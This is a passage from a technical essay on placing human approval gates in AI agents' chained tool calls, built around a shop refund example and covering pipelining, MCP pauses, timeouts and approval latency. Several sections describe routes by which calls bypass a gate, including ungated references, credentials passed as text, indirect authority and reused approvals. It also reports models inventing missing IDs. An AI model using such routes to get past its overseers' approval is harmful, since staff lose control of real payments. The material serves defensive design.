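2. The forwarder asks a separate switch whether refunds are allowed, and the answer is yes.
3. A member of staff turns the switch off and receives confirmation.
4. The forwarder acts on the answer it already has and passes on the refund.

Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the failure in E code spread over three processes. Their repair puts the switch and the forwarding in one object, so nothing can happen between the check and the call. The model checker Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired design without finding a violation. That is good evidence for the design, although the model contained only a few objects and at most four messages at once. An attacker who flooded the network could still delay the message that turns the switch off.

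Their patterns withdraw access rather than approve single actions. But a shop that lets staff withdraw an approval would face the same race if it kept approvals in a separate service. The gate could read "approved", a staff member could then withdraw the approval, and the refund would still go out. Keeping the approval record in the gate itself would prevent this.

#### References and keys that get past the forwarder

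A simple forwarder also fails if the target hands out direct access to itself, as Miller and Shapiro point out for the caretaker. Suppose the order lookup returned an object with its own refund method, where the earlier examples had a plain record. The agent could then write:

```
receipt := order <- refund()
```

This call goes to the order object and never reaches the gate on the shop's refund tool. Pipelining makes this harder to spot because the agent can send the call before anyone has seen what the lookup returned.

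A membrane is a forwarder that also wraps every reference passing through it, in either direction. The agent would therefore receive a wrapped order, and a refund call on it would go back through the gate. Stefan and Mitchell found no violation of this property in their model of membranes.

However, membranes can't wrap a capability that is passed as ordinary text. Stefan and Mitchell show this with TahoeLAFS, a distributed file system in which a capability is a string of characters. People with read-only access to a folder should get only read-only access to the files inside. But if someone with full access pastes their own capability into one of those files, a read-only user can read it and gain full access.

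An agent could get around a gate in the same way, because passwords, access keys and payment links are also text. If an order note contained a key to the payment service, an agent with internet access could use it to issue a refund directly. Code Mode reduces this risk because the program that the model writes never receives the tools' credentials, and the runtime blocks outside network connections by default.

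Checking the agent's own references isn't enough either. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program can do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can cause others to do. If Bob has no permission to read a file but Alice sends him copies, he has the authority to read it. Similarly, the shop's agent might have an ungated tool for closing complaints, and closing a complaint might automatically trigger a refund. A gate on the refund tool that applied only to the agent's own calls would not cover that refund.

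#### Calls that go to another machine

A pipelined call may also reach a machine that has no gate. Suppose the shop's order server returns a reference to an order object on a payment company's server. Under the rules Miller and colleagues describe, E forwards the pipelined refund call to the payment company. If the shop's gate checks only calls to the refund tool on the shop's own server, the refund bypasses it.

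Cap'n Proto's third level of protocol features, which some implementations may not support, lets calls bypass an intermediary. When machine A sends machine B a reference to an object on machine C, B opens its own connection to C and calls the object directly. After the first refund, the harness could therefore send further refund requests straight to the payment company without involving the shop's server.

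The simplest protection is to put the gate on the payment company's server, next to the function that moves the money. If the shop doesn't control that server, it could use a membrane to replace the payment company's reference with one of its own. Refund calls would then come back through the shop, so the job would lose the shorter route. Neither source covers approval across three machines, so both remedies are inferences from how references work.

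### What a working gate can't replace

Even if no refund or related email goes out without approval, the agent has still written the whole chain of calls before seeing any results. If the order record contains a note that the shop has already paid the refund, only the member of staff can catch it. They may well miss it, because a gate that shows the refund call's arguments displays the order number and the amount, but not the note. The shop could fix part of this by making the gate display the whole record.

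The model also has fewer chances to change its plan. A later version of *The Heart of Spritely* describes an error as a service to the caller, who can then make new plans or at least stop acting on assumptions that no longer hold. When a person rejects a call in OpenRouter's toolkit, the model receives an explanation and takes it into account in its next response. A pipelined agent can also learn about a refusal, but only after the server has run all the calls that didn't depend on the refused one.

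The member of staff also loses some freedom. In a step-by-step job, they could reply, "Refund half, and apologise for the delay," and the model would then write an email to match. In a pipelined job, the agent may have already written an email that says "We have refunded your $60 in full", with a placeholder for the receipt number. If the member of staff changes the amount to $30 at the gate, the customer gets an email with the right receipt number but the wrong amount. The member of staff can therefore safely only approve or reject the refund as it stands, unless the shop discards the rest of the chain and runs the model again.

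How much this matters depends on the step. There is little to reconsider between finding a customer and finding their latest order, but much more between reading the order and issuing the refund, so that is a sensible place to break the chain and run the model again. The agent could still pipeline the two lookups, and then the refund and the email.

If the shop requires approval only for refunds and lets the agent send the whole chain at once, the position of the gate has these effects:

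| Gate | Does the refund wait? | What the reviewer sees | Email with the receipt number | "On its way" email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness, when a result returns | No | Nothing, or the order after the refund | Goes out | Goes out |
| In the harness, before it sends a call | Yes | A placeholder for the order | Waits | Waits only if the harness holds all later calls |
| At the refund tool | Yes | Order 5172, $60 | Waits | Goes out |
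| At the tools, with a permit for both the refund and the email | Yes | Order 5172, $60 | Waits | Waits |

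## What do current agent products do when a chain of calls needs approval?

Most current agent products chain calls through programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that makes several tool calls. This removes the model turns between calls, but the network round trips remain because the program waits for each result before making a call that needs it. When a call comes up for approval, its arguments are therefore real values instead of the placeholders that promise pipelining in the strict sense uses to avoid those round trips.

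In JavaScript, the refund job might look like this:

```
const customer = await tools.find_customer({ name: "Dana Reyes" });
const order = await tools.latest_order({ customer: customer.id });
const receipt = await tools.refund({ order: order.id, amount: order.total });
await tools.send_email({ to: customer.email, receipt: receipt.number });
```

The "await" keyword makes the program wait for a result before it continues. The model needs one turn to write the program and another to report that the job is done.

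| How the agent makes the four calls | Model turns | Round trips to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 5 | 4 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 2 | 4 |
| Promise pipelining, with all tools on one server | 2 | 1 |

A program can also include conditional steps, which a pipelined chain can't. This one could check the order's status and skip the refund if the shop has already paid it. But the model has to write that check before seeing the order, so the check would probably miss a free-text note about an earlier refund.

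### Strict pipelining in agent products

No agent product or protocol appears to combine strict promise pipelining with human approval. The closest is a set of tools for running communities on Discord, a chat service. cappylab's *Pipeline* describes how an agent can send several dependent calls in one MCP request, for example to post an announcement, schedule an event and grant someone a role. A later step can contain a marker such as `{{step1.id}}`, which the server replaces with the real ID after running the first step, and the agent never sees the ID.

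If a step fails, the server runs none of the later steps, even those that don't depend on it. This rule is stricter than E's and would stop the "on its way" email after a failed refund. The documentation describes no approval step. It presents such jobs as "all or nothing", but the announcement stays up if scheduling the event fails.

A refund job built this way would have the placeholder problem again. A harness that asks for approval by tool name would receive one call to a tool named mcp_pipeline, with the refund inside its arguments and a marker in place of the order number.

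Cloudflare has both pipelining and approvals, but in different places. Its *capnweb*, a guide for people and coding agents working on one of the company's software projects, describes pipelined calls between a server and the program that manages a workspace. These calls are part of the workspace's underlying infrastructure, not a way for a model to chain tool calls, and the guide describes no approvals.

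Code Mode has approvals, but its connectors, which link the model's program to outside services, don't appear to accept pipelined calls. Cloudflare sends each connector call through Workers RPC, its built-in system for remote calls, to a function that takes a method name and arguments. Workers RPC has a form of promise pipelining, but according to Cloudflare's documentation for Cap'n Web, it doesn't yet let a program put a promise in a call's arguments, which the refund job needs to do.

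### What the approver sees

OpenAI runs the model's program on its own servers, in an isolated environment without direct network access. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes what happens when the program calls a tool that the application runs.

1. The program pauses. OpenAI sends the application the program's source code and the pending call, including the tool's name and arguments.
2. The application runs the tool.
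3. The application returns the result, labelled with the IDs of the call and the program.
4. The program continues, and may pause again at the next call.

The application doesn't have to run the tool immediately, so it can pause for approval before step 2. The staff member would see a refund of $60 on order 5172. The application could also show them the rest of the program, including the email that comes next. In the ordinary loop they can't see that email, because the model hasn't written it yet.

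OpenAI's servers can also call MCP tools without going through the application. For these calls, a developer can use the require_approval setting to pause the program until someone approves.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a similar design that uses Python. The code pauses whenever it calls a tool that the application runs, and the application receives the real arguments. The code can't call tools from Anthropic's MCP connector.

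A program can also make several calls at once. If it requests the refund and the "on its way" email together, the application receives both calls before either has run. The application has to hold both, or the email can go out before anyone has decided about the refund.

### Keeping approvals out of the program

OpenAI advises developers to use direct tool calls by default for writes and approval-sensitive actions, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary", even though its programs can pause. It recommends programs for dependent calls when the data flow is predictable.

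If the shop followed this advice, the model would write a program for the two lookups, read the result, and then directly request the refund and then the email. That would take four model turns, only one fewer than the ordinary loop, but the model would read the whole order before requesting the refund.

OpenAI and Anthropic let developers specify whether the model may call a tool directly, from a program, or both. The default is direct calls only. Anthropic describes the setting as guidance for its model, Claude, so the setting alone may not keep a shop's refunds out of programs. Both companies label each call with its caller, so the application can reject a refund that comes from a program.

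OpenAI also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, and to require approval in the application before high-impact actions, regardless of the caller. This is the most useful part of the guidance because these safeguards still work if the model chooses the wrong route.

Cloudflare notes that one of its older functions for building a Code Mode tool leaves out any tools marked as needing approval, so the model's program can't call them. Only the newer runtime can pause a program partway through.

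### When the approver is slow

In Anthropic's system, the code waits about four minutes for a result (270 seconds, according to the documented error message). If none arrives, the call fails with a timeout error, and Claude reads the error and typically retries the call. The limit is meant for slow tools, but it also applies when a person hasn't yet decided whether to approve the call.

Suppose the member of staff is away for ten minutes. If Claude keeps retrying, and its own running time is negligible, this is what happens:

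| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The code requests the refund, and the application asks for approval |
| 4:30 | The call times out, and Claude requests the refund again |
| 9:00 | The second call times out, and Claude requests the refund a third time |
| 10:00 | The member of staff returns to three requests for the same refund |

The timeout itself is safe, since no money moves without approval. But if expired requests stay in the application's pending list and the application still pays when someone approves them, the shop could refund the order three times. The code is waiting only for the third request, so it wouldn't receive the receipts for the first two.

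A retry can also repeat earlier actions. An uncaught timeout error ends the program, and Claude may then write a new one that starts from the beginning. Repeating the two lookups is harmless, but if the first program sent an email before requesting the refund, the new one could send the email again.

The application could withdraw each request from the list before its 270 seconds are up. Anthropic's response also includes an expiry time for the container, the isolated environment where the code runs, but that time falls after the call has timed out. An application that relied on it would keep offering timed-out requests for approval. The refund tool could also block a second refund for the same order, which would protect the shop if someone approved an old request.

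For approvals that take longer, the simplest solution is to make the refund a direct call, so that no paused code can time out. Anthropic lists programmatic calling as a weak fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls. OpenAI's guide mentions no comparable deadline, but advises developers to make functions safe to repeat where possible.

An application can also build approval into its own workflow. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* recommends MCP tools for questions that people should answer within minutes, and Cloudflare's Workflows product for approvals that could take months or years. In one expense example, an approval request expires after seven days. In another example, the application sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24.

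### Pausing by running the program again

Code Mode can wait for a slow approver because it reruns the program after approval instead of keeping it paused. Cloudflare calls each run a pass.

| Call | First pass | Second pass, after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find customer | Runs | Returns the recorded result |
| Find latest order | Runs | Returns the recorded result |
| Refund $60 on order 5172 | Waits for approval, and the program stops | Runs |
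| Send email | Not reached | Runs |

Cloudflare's runtime numbers each call and stores its arguments and result in a database, so a request for approval can outlast the server process that created it. By default, a paused run counts as stale after 24 hours, according to Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference*, but the request stays open unless the application runs the clean-up function.

On the second pass, each call must use the same tool and arguments as the call with the same number on the first pass, or the run ends with an error. This check also means that if someone approves a $60 refund on order 5172, a changed program can't use that approval to refund a different order or amount.

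The same rule limits what programs can do. The current time and random numbers change between passes, so a program has to record these values once and reuse them. Parallel calls are harder to handle. If a program requests the customer's order history and the stock level together, the two calls may arrive in a different order on the second pass. Their numbers would then no longer match, and the run would end. Cloudflare therefore advises making calls one after another in any program that might pause, although parallel calls would be faster.

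Recorded results can also go out of date. If the staff member approves the refund after 20 hours, the program uses the order details from the day before. A developer can set the order lookup to run again on each pass. If the total had changed, the refund's arguments would change too, and the run would end before paying. A new note on the order wouldn't stop the run, because the refund call doesn't use the note.

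#### Approving a run instead of an action

The documented interface has a weakness that Cloudflare doesn't discuss. The application has to give both the run ID and the call number to reject an action, but only the run ID to approve one.

Suppose a program makes two refunds, and two members of staff are looking at the first request. One approves it, so the program makes the first refund and pauses at the second. If the other person then clicks "approve" on their old screen, the application could approve the second refund, which neither of them has read. This would be much less likely if the application checked which call was pending just before passing on an approval.

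A server failure can also leave the shop uncertain. The runtime marks a call as "executing" before it runs and as "applied" once it has stored the result. If the server stops between the two marks, the shop can't tell from the log whether the refund went through, and an approval won't restart the run. E has the same problem when a reply gets lost.

#### Keeping the program paused

*Code Mode internals* describes a different way to pause, used by the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw keeps the paused program in memory or saves a snapshot of its state, depending on which engine runs the program. The program later continues from where it stopped instead of starting again, so parallel calls don't cause mismatches. But paused programs are lost when OpenClaw restarts, and each OpenClaw process can hold at most 64. The feature is experimental and off by default.

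OpenClaw applies its usual approval rules to every call a program makes. It also lets a tool be marked as sequential, so that later calls wait for its result. If the refund tool were marked this way, an "on its way" email requested right after it would wait for the approver, even though the email doesn't use the receipt. But a refusal also counts as a result, so the email could still go out after a refusal unless the resulting error ended the program first.

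### When the approver refuses

In Code Mode, a refusal ends the run, so the program can't go on to send the email. The application can separately request a rollback of earlier actions.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs leave more of the handling of a refusal to the program. The application must still return a result to the paused call, and the program continues with that result. If the result were a record containing only the word "refused", the JavaScript program at the start of this section would find no receipt number in it and would still go on to send the email. The customer could then get a message about a refund that the shop had refused, with a blank where the receipt number belongs.

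A pipelined chain would be safer here because a refusal that breaks the promise stops every call that needs the receipt. To get the same protection without pipelining, either the program has to check for a refusal before continuing, or the application has to remember the refusal and reject the email itself.

Anthropic also restricts what a reviewer can say to Claude. While a program is waiting, the application can return only tool results, not messages to Claude. A reply such as "Refund half, and apologise for the delay" would go to the program, which was probably written to handle a receipt. Claude would see the reply only if the program printed it or failed with an error that included it.

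### Pausing a single call in MCP

MCP lets a tool pause its own call, whether the call comes from a program or the ordinary loop. Before July 2026, a tool's server could get an answer from the user during a call by sending its own request to the agent's software. Caldeira explains that many servers kept the unfinished call in memory and a connection open while they waited. The approval could then fail if the network closed the idle connection or an update replaced the server holding the call.

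The July 2026 version of MCP no longer supports this method. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a refund that needs approval works like this:

1. The harness calls the refund tool with order 5172 and $60.
2. The server replies that it needs input. It sends a question for the user and a string called requestState, which can hold whatever the server will need later. The first request is now over.
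3. The harness shows the question to the member of staff. The server doesn't have to remember the call.
4. The harness sends the refund call again as a new request, with the answer and an exact copy of the string.
5. The server checks the string and the answer, then makes the refund.

The string passes through the agent's software, so the server must assume an attacker could have changed it. If the string affects what the server allows, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any altered copy. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. These checks would prevent an approval for a $60 refund from being used for a $600 refund or by another user.

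These checks don't stop an approval from being used twice. If the reply to step 4 gets lost and the harness sends the approved call again, the shop could pay two refunds. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to enforce single use themselves when an action must happen only once.

The short expiry time is again a problem for slow approvers. In Caldeira's demonstration, which asks a person to confirm a destructive database change, the string is valid for five minutes, and the server rejects any later answer. That is barely longer than Anthropic's 270 seconds. The specification sets no limit, so a shop could allow a full day, but a stolen approval would then stay usable for longer.

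If nobody answers, the refund doesn't happen. A server can send a question only if the agent's software has declared that it supports that kind of question. A refund tool that can't request approval should not issue the refund, but the protocol leaves that choice to the tool's developer.

The pause covers only one call. The harness may send other requests in the meantime, and MCP has no rule that makes the "on its way" email wait for the refund, so the harness or the model's program has to enforce that order.

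MCP's mechanism could also add approval to a pipelined chain like cappylab's, though this design is untested. The server would run the two lookups, stop at the refund and ask a member of staff to approve $60 for order 5172. It could put the lookup results in the protected string, so that the second request continued from the refund instead of repeating the lookups. The member of staff would see real values, and the agent would still have sent the whole chain in one request.

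## How much time does pipelining save when a person must approve?

A gate at the refund tool lets the shop pipeline the whole refund job and still have a staff member approve the refund. The time saved depends on five quantities, listed below with illustrative values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund job |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of calls in the chain | 4 |
| m | Time for one model turn | 3 s |
| r | Time for one round trip to a tool | 0.1 s |
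| t | Time for one tool to run | 1 s |
| h | Wait for approval | Varies |

In the ordinary loop, every call requires a model turn, a round trip and the tool's running time. A program needs only one model turn for the whole chain, and a pipelined chain needs one model turn and one round trip. The tools take the same time in all three cases, and the agent waits for approval once.

| Method | Total time | Refund job, before adding h |
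|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | n(m + r + t) + h | 16.4 s |
| Programmatic tool calling | m + n(r + t) + h | 7.4 s |
| Promise pipelining, with all tools on one server | m + r + nt + h | 7.1 s |

These formulas leave out the final model turn, in which the agent reports that the job is complete, because it adds the same 3 seconds to each method.

Pipelining saves (n − 1)(m + r), or 9.3 seconds, over the ordinary method. Nine of those seconds come from removing three model turns, and only 0.3 seconds from removing three round trips. Programmatic tool calling already removes the model turns, so a product that uses it gains little from strict pipelining unless its network is slow. With a round trip of 0.6 seconds, pipelining would save such a product 1.8 seconds.

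### How long people take to approve

Pipelining saves 9.3 seconds whether the person takes three seconds or three hours to answer, because the approval wait, h, cancels out in the subtraction. A longer wait therefore makes the saving a smaller share of the total time.

| Wait for approval | Ordinary loop | Pipelined | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 s | 7.1 s | 57% |
| 3.2 seconds (an automatic review) | 19.6 s | 10.3 s | 47% |
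| 1.4 minutes | 100.4 s | 91.1 s | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 30 min 16.4 s | 30 min 7.1 s | 0.5% |
| 3.9 hours | 3 h 54 min 16 s | 3 h 54 min 7 s | 0.07% |

Good data on approval waits is scarce, and the three human waits in the table come from indirect evidence. The 1.4 minutes is the median gap before a user's next message in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected logs of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex. One gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. These are pauses between requests, when the user may be reading a long answer or having lunch, so they may not match the time someone takes to approve an action.

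Judging by the same logs, people rarely approved individual calls. For most Codex calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the total time from request to result with the tool's own running time. The difference, which can include waiting for approval, was at most 0.24 seconds for 90% of these calls, too short for a person to read and answer a request. At the 99th percentile it was 10 seconds, which they suspect was due to people approving shell commands.

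*Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) uses 30 minutes as a reference point for approvals that people give when they get round to them. Choi and Joshi based the figure on research showing that people take tens of minutes to answer email, and on the hours people take to review agent-written code. The figure is plausible, but nobody measured it at an approval gate. Their experiments used synthetic waits averaging 30 minutes.

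The 3.9 hours was measured for code review, which is a bigger job than approving a refund. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half. The extra time was probably spent queueing rather than reading carefully, because reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, from 1.01 per review in their first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last.

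The wait for approval may also have no upper limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely, whereas a call in one of Anthropic's paused programs times out after about four minutes.

If a person takes minutes to answer, the shop loses little time by breaking the chain after the lookups so that the model reads the order before requesting the refund. The job then takes 2m + 2r + nt + h, or 10.2 seconds plus the wait. That is 3.1 seconds longer than sending everything at once, or less than 0.2% of a job with a 30-minute wait.

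Pipelining saves more on long chains. A chain of 100 dependent calls would save about 307 seconds, or 14% of the total time, even with a 30-minute wait. But few jobs contain 100 calls in a row that the model can write without seeing any results.

### Are the machine times realistic?

In the TraceLab logs, the median step took 4.9 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time. The averages were much higher, at 11.5 and 16.8 seconds, because a few tool calls ran for minutes. Pipelining saves more with either the medians or the averages than in the refund example, but neither changes the result much when a person must approve.

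| Values used for m and t | Ordinary loop, before h | Pipelined, before h | Saving with a 30-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund example: 3 s and 1 s | 16.4 s | 7.1 s | 0.5% |
| TraceLab medians: 4.9 s and 0.1 s | 20.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.8% |
| TraceLab averages: 11.5 s and 16.8 s | 113.6 s | 78.8 s | 1.8% |

(The table keeps four calls and a round trip of 0.1 seconds throughout.)

The illustrative 1 second per tool is also close to the median of 1.10 seconds that Choi and Joshi quote from another set of coding-agent traces, where the 90th percentile was 2.03 seconds. The current version of the work they cite, *Idleness is Relative* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows a wider spread. Between 44% and 72% of the gaps between model turns lasted under two seconds, depending on the set of traces. The longer gaps, which include waits for people, made up 99% of all gap time.

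The formulas omit the extra time a model needs to write a chain of four calls rather than one, which inflates the estimated saving from pipelining. The Codex models in TraceLab wrote a median of about 61 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If the chain needed 100 more tokens than a single call, writing it would take about 1.6 seconds longer, and the saving would fall from 9.3 to 7.7 seconds.

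Anthropic has published measurements of programmatic tool calling, but they cover tokens, cost and task performance rather than time.

| Where Anthropic measured it | Effect of programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|
| Project-management benchmark with 75 tools | 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Web-research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens, performance 11% better on average |
| Customers' requests that offer the model 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20–40% fewer tokens |
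| τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs | About 8% higher cost, same scores |

Programs save tokens when they process large results that the model would otherwise read. In τ²-bench, the agent makes only one or two calls in a row before its next turn, so they save little there, and starting the program's container and writing the code cost extra. The refund job looks more like τ²-bench than a search through thousands of records. A shop that switched to programs might therefore pay slightly more to finish each refund a few seconds sooner.

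Many businesses wouldn't notice those seconds. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of agent builders conducted from July to October 2025. Of 53 deployed agents, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 agents. Fifteen of these could work in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only five, including voice agents, had to respond in real time. Seconds matter a great deal in a phone call, but a caller won't wait 30 minutes for an approval, so pipelining helps these agents mainly with actions that need no human approval.

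### Asking once instead of twice

Pipelining can't shorten h, so a shop that wants faster refunds has to combine approval requests, do other work during the wait, or ask for approval less often.

Suppose the shop requires approval for both the refund and the email, and each answer takes 30 minutes.

```
Asked separately:  lookups | wait 30 min | refund | wait 30 min | email
Asked together:    lookups | wait 30 min | refund | email
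```

| | Ordinary loop | Pipelined |
|---|---|---|
| Asked separately | 60 min 16.4 s | 60 min 7.1 s |
| Asked together | Not possible | 30 min 7.1 s |

Asking once saves 30 minutes, almost 200 times as much as pipelining alone. More generally, merging k requests into one saves (k − 1)h if the reviewer answers the merged request as quickly as a single one. That seems reasonable when most of the wait is queueing, since the merged request queues only once and takes only a little longer to read.

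Pipelining helps here indirectly. A pipelined chain contains both the refund and the email from the start, so the approval gate can present them together, whereas in the ordinary loop the email doesn't exist until after the refund.

Some jobs need approval from two people, such as a manager and someone from the fraud team. One person's answer can't stand in for the other's, but the shop can ask both at the same time, so the job waits only for the slower answer. That wait is usually longer than one person's average. If each answer takes 30 minutes on average, and the times are independent and exponentially distributed (a common model of random waits), the slower answer takes 45 minutes on average. Asking one person after the other would take 60 minutes on average.

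Prompts usually cover one action each, but Wang and colleagues cite IsolateGPT as an exception. It groups related actions into a single decision to reduce the number of prompts while still showing each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied how software practitioners handle permission requests. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster. Only 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read the requests carefully, but 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. Those who refused may find merged requests more acceptable than none.

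### Asking less often

A shop can also send fewer refunds to a person. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a formula for the average time per case when only some cases need human review. In this section's notation, with q as the share that goes to a person, it is:

average time = machine time + q × h

If one refund in five needs a 30-minute approval, the average wait across all refunds is six minutes. Reducing the share that needs approval from 20% to 19% would save an average of 18 seconds per refund, about twice as much as pipelining the whole job would.

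The formula is a theoretical illustration, but the same work describes a real system with this pattern. A US lender uses agents to check the identity of credit applicants. About four in five cases finish the same day without a reviewer, and human reviewers finish the rest within a week. Making the agents a few seconds faster would not noticeably shorten the time for either group. Sending fewer cases to reviewers would shorten the average time a lot, although each case that still needed review would take as long as before.

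This gives businesses an incentive to require approval for fewer jobs, because that is the easiest way to speed up the average job. For instance, a shop might raise its approval limit from $50 to $100, and the $60 refund on order 5172 would then go through without review. That could be sensible if small refunds rarely go wrong, but the time saved comes from giving up oversight, whether or not the agent pipelines its calls.

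### What a paused agent costs

Waiting for approval also uses computing resources. As a language model reads text, the server stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. The cache normally sits in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), which is fast but scarce. During the wait, the operator can keep the agent's cache there, move it to the server's ordinary memory, or delete it and rebuild it later.

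Choi and Joshi measured the trade-off on a server with four GPUs running Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They took customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and cut each one off just before the first action that needed the customer's confirmation.

| With 72 paused agents | Effect on active agents | Delay before a resumed agent's first token |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the caches in GPU memory | 41% fewer completed requests | 66–75 ms |
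| Let the server delete caches when it needs space | Almost none | 687–705 ms |

Resuming takes about ten times as long if the cache has been deleted, but nobody will notice the extra 0.6 seconds or so after half an hour. But the 41% loss affects other users for as long as the agents stay paused. Based on Choi and Joshi's cost estimates, moving a cache to ordinary memory becomes cheaper than keeping it on the GPU after about one second, and deleting and rebuilding it becomes cheaper than keeping it there after just under two minutes.

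Longer waits also mean more paused agents. By Little's law, the average number paused equals the rate at which agents pause multiplied by the average wait. If the server's agents together make one approval request every ten seconds and each answer takes 30 minutes, an average of 180 agents are waiting. On this server, the caches of about 81 agents would fill the GPU memory reserved for them.

Choi and Joshi's remedy moves caches to ordinary memory and, for some patterns of waiting, deletes them after a time that depends on the load. In their tests, active agents completed 23–51% more requests than with the standard server software. They simulated both the approvals and the waits and tested only one family of models, so the gain in a real product could differ.

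Pipelining alone doesn't remove the need to keep or rebuild the cache, because the model still has to read the outcome and report to the user. But unlike the ordinary loop, a pipelined chain can finish without the model after approval. If the shop sent staff a fixed notice instead of a report written by the model, it could delete the cache as soon as the agent had sent the chain.

### Doing other work during the wait

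An agent can keep working while it waits for a person's approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes non-blocking approval in a commercial system for managing work orders, where 20 of the 85 tools require approval.

1. The agent calls a tool that needs approval. The system saves the call with its exact arguments and sends a request to the approver.
2. The agent immediately gets an ID for the pending approval, with no result yet.
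3. The agent can move on to another task, plan an alternative, or tell the user that the action is waiting.
4. If the approver agrees, the system runs the saved call and notifies the agent. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason.

During a 30-minute wait, an agent could finish about 109 other jobs of 16.4 seconds each, if none of them needed approval. But the customer would still wait 30 minutes for the refund.

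The saved call has to remain stored until the person answers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a failure in which a harness that is shutting down answers an open request with "cancel", which the model takes as the user's refusal. Storing requests outside the harness, as Pan and Hou's system does, should make this failure less likely.

#### Can one model keep track of several tasks?

In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models switch between tasks while waiting for results. They gave 19 models sets of two or three unrelated tasks and delayed the result of each tool call. A model could make one call per turn, and a set counted as complete only if every task in it was correct.

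The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 38% of the sets, but only 26% when each result was delayed by two turns. Qwen-Max, however, improved from 26% to 31% with longer delays. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The benchmark is also only a rough guide to how an agent would cope with a 30-minute wait, because it used delays of a few turns and no human approvals.

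Weaker models often continued with a task before a result they needed had arrived, and sometimes invented the missing value. In the refund job, such a model might look up a customer and then request the orders for a made-up customer ID. Pipelining might prevent some of these errors, because the model could put a promise where the ID belongs, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

A simpler solution is to give each task its own agent. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for personal AI agents, several agents can wait for approval at once. The software uses a unique ID for each request to return the answer to the right agent, so no model has to track which of its tasks is waiting for which answer.

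#### When other work isn't really separate

Other work is safe to continue only if the pending decision can't affect it. In the credit-checking system, the compliance team dropped an identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but a person had to approve the new policy before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept processing applications under the old policy and put customers through a check they no longer needed, a mistake that internal audit discovered. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* suggests sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval, which would prevent the error but make more cases wait for a person.

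Agents can also make the wait longer by sending requests faster than staff can answer them. If the shop's staff can answer 30 requests an hour and its agents start sending 40, the backlog grows by 10 requests every hour. After an eight-hour day, a new request would join a queue of 80 and wait more than two and a half hours.

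## Can a person approve the whole chain in advance?

A shop could avoid pausing mid-job by asking for approval before the job starts. The agent writes out the whole chain, a member of staff reads and approves it once, and the chain runs to the end. *Osprey* (2025) describes a system for particle accelerators that works this way. It generates a complete plan before calling any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes on the machine. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a similar plan mode.

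Approving the whole chain in advance replaces several requests with one, so there is only one wait for approval. The reviewer can also see the combined effect of the steps, as with a gate at the commit, but before any step has run.

### Do people read the plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. People who took part in planning and execution could correct flawed plans and mistakes. But plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong, and in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse.

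Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their coding agents write. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or expected to inspect the code later. That is reasonable for code, but a refund goes through before anyone inspects it.

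Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that shows a plan's assumptions and decisions separately and lets people comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with their agent's usual plan mode.

| | Usual plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Separate questions, corrections and comments | 54 | 83 |
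| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The better display made the developers more willing to approve, but it did not significantly improve their scores on a three-question quiz testing their understanding of the code and the plan. A quiz that short, with only 16 people, could easily miss a modest improvement.

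As the last row of the table shows, an agent interprets a plan written in prose and may leave parts out. A pipelined chain avoids this problem because the server runs the calls exactly as the agent wrote them. The reviewer knows which steps will run, but not which values they will use.

### Approving limits instead of values

Before the refund job starts, the plan has many blanks.

| Step | What the reviewer knows | What nobody knows yet |
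|---|---|---|
| Find customer | The name, Dana Reyes | Customer ID and email address |
| Find latest order | It belongs to that customer | Order number, contents and price |
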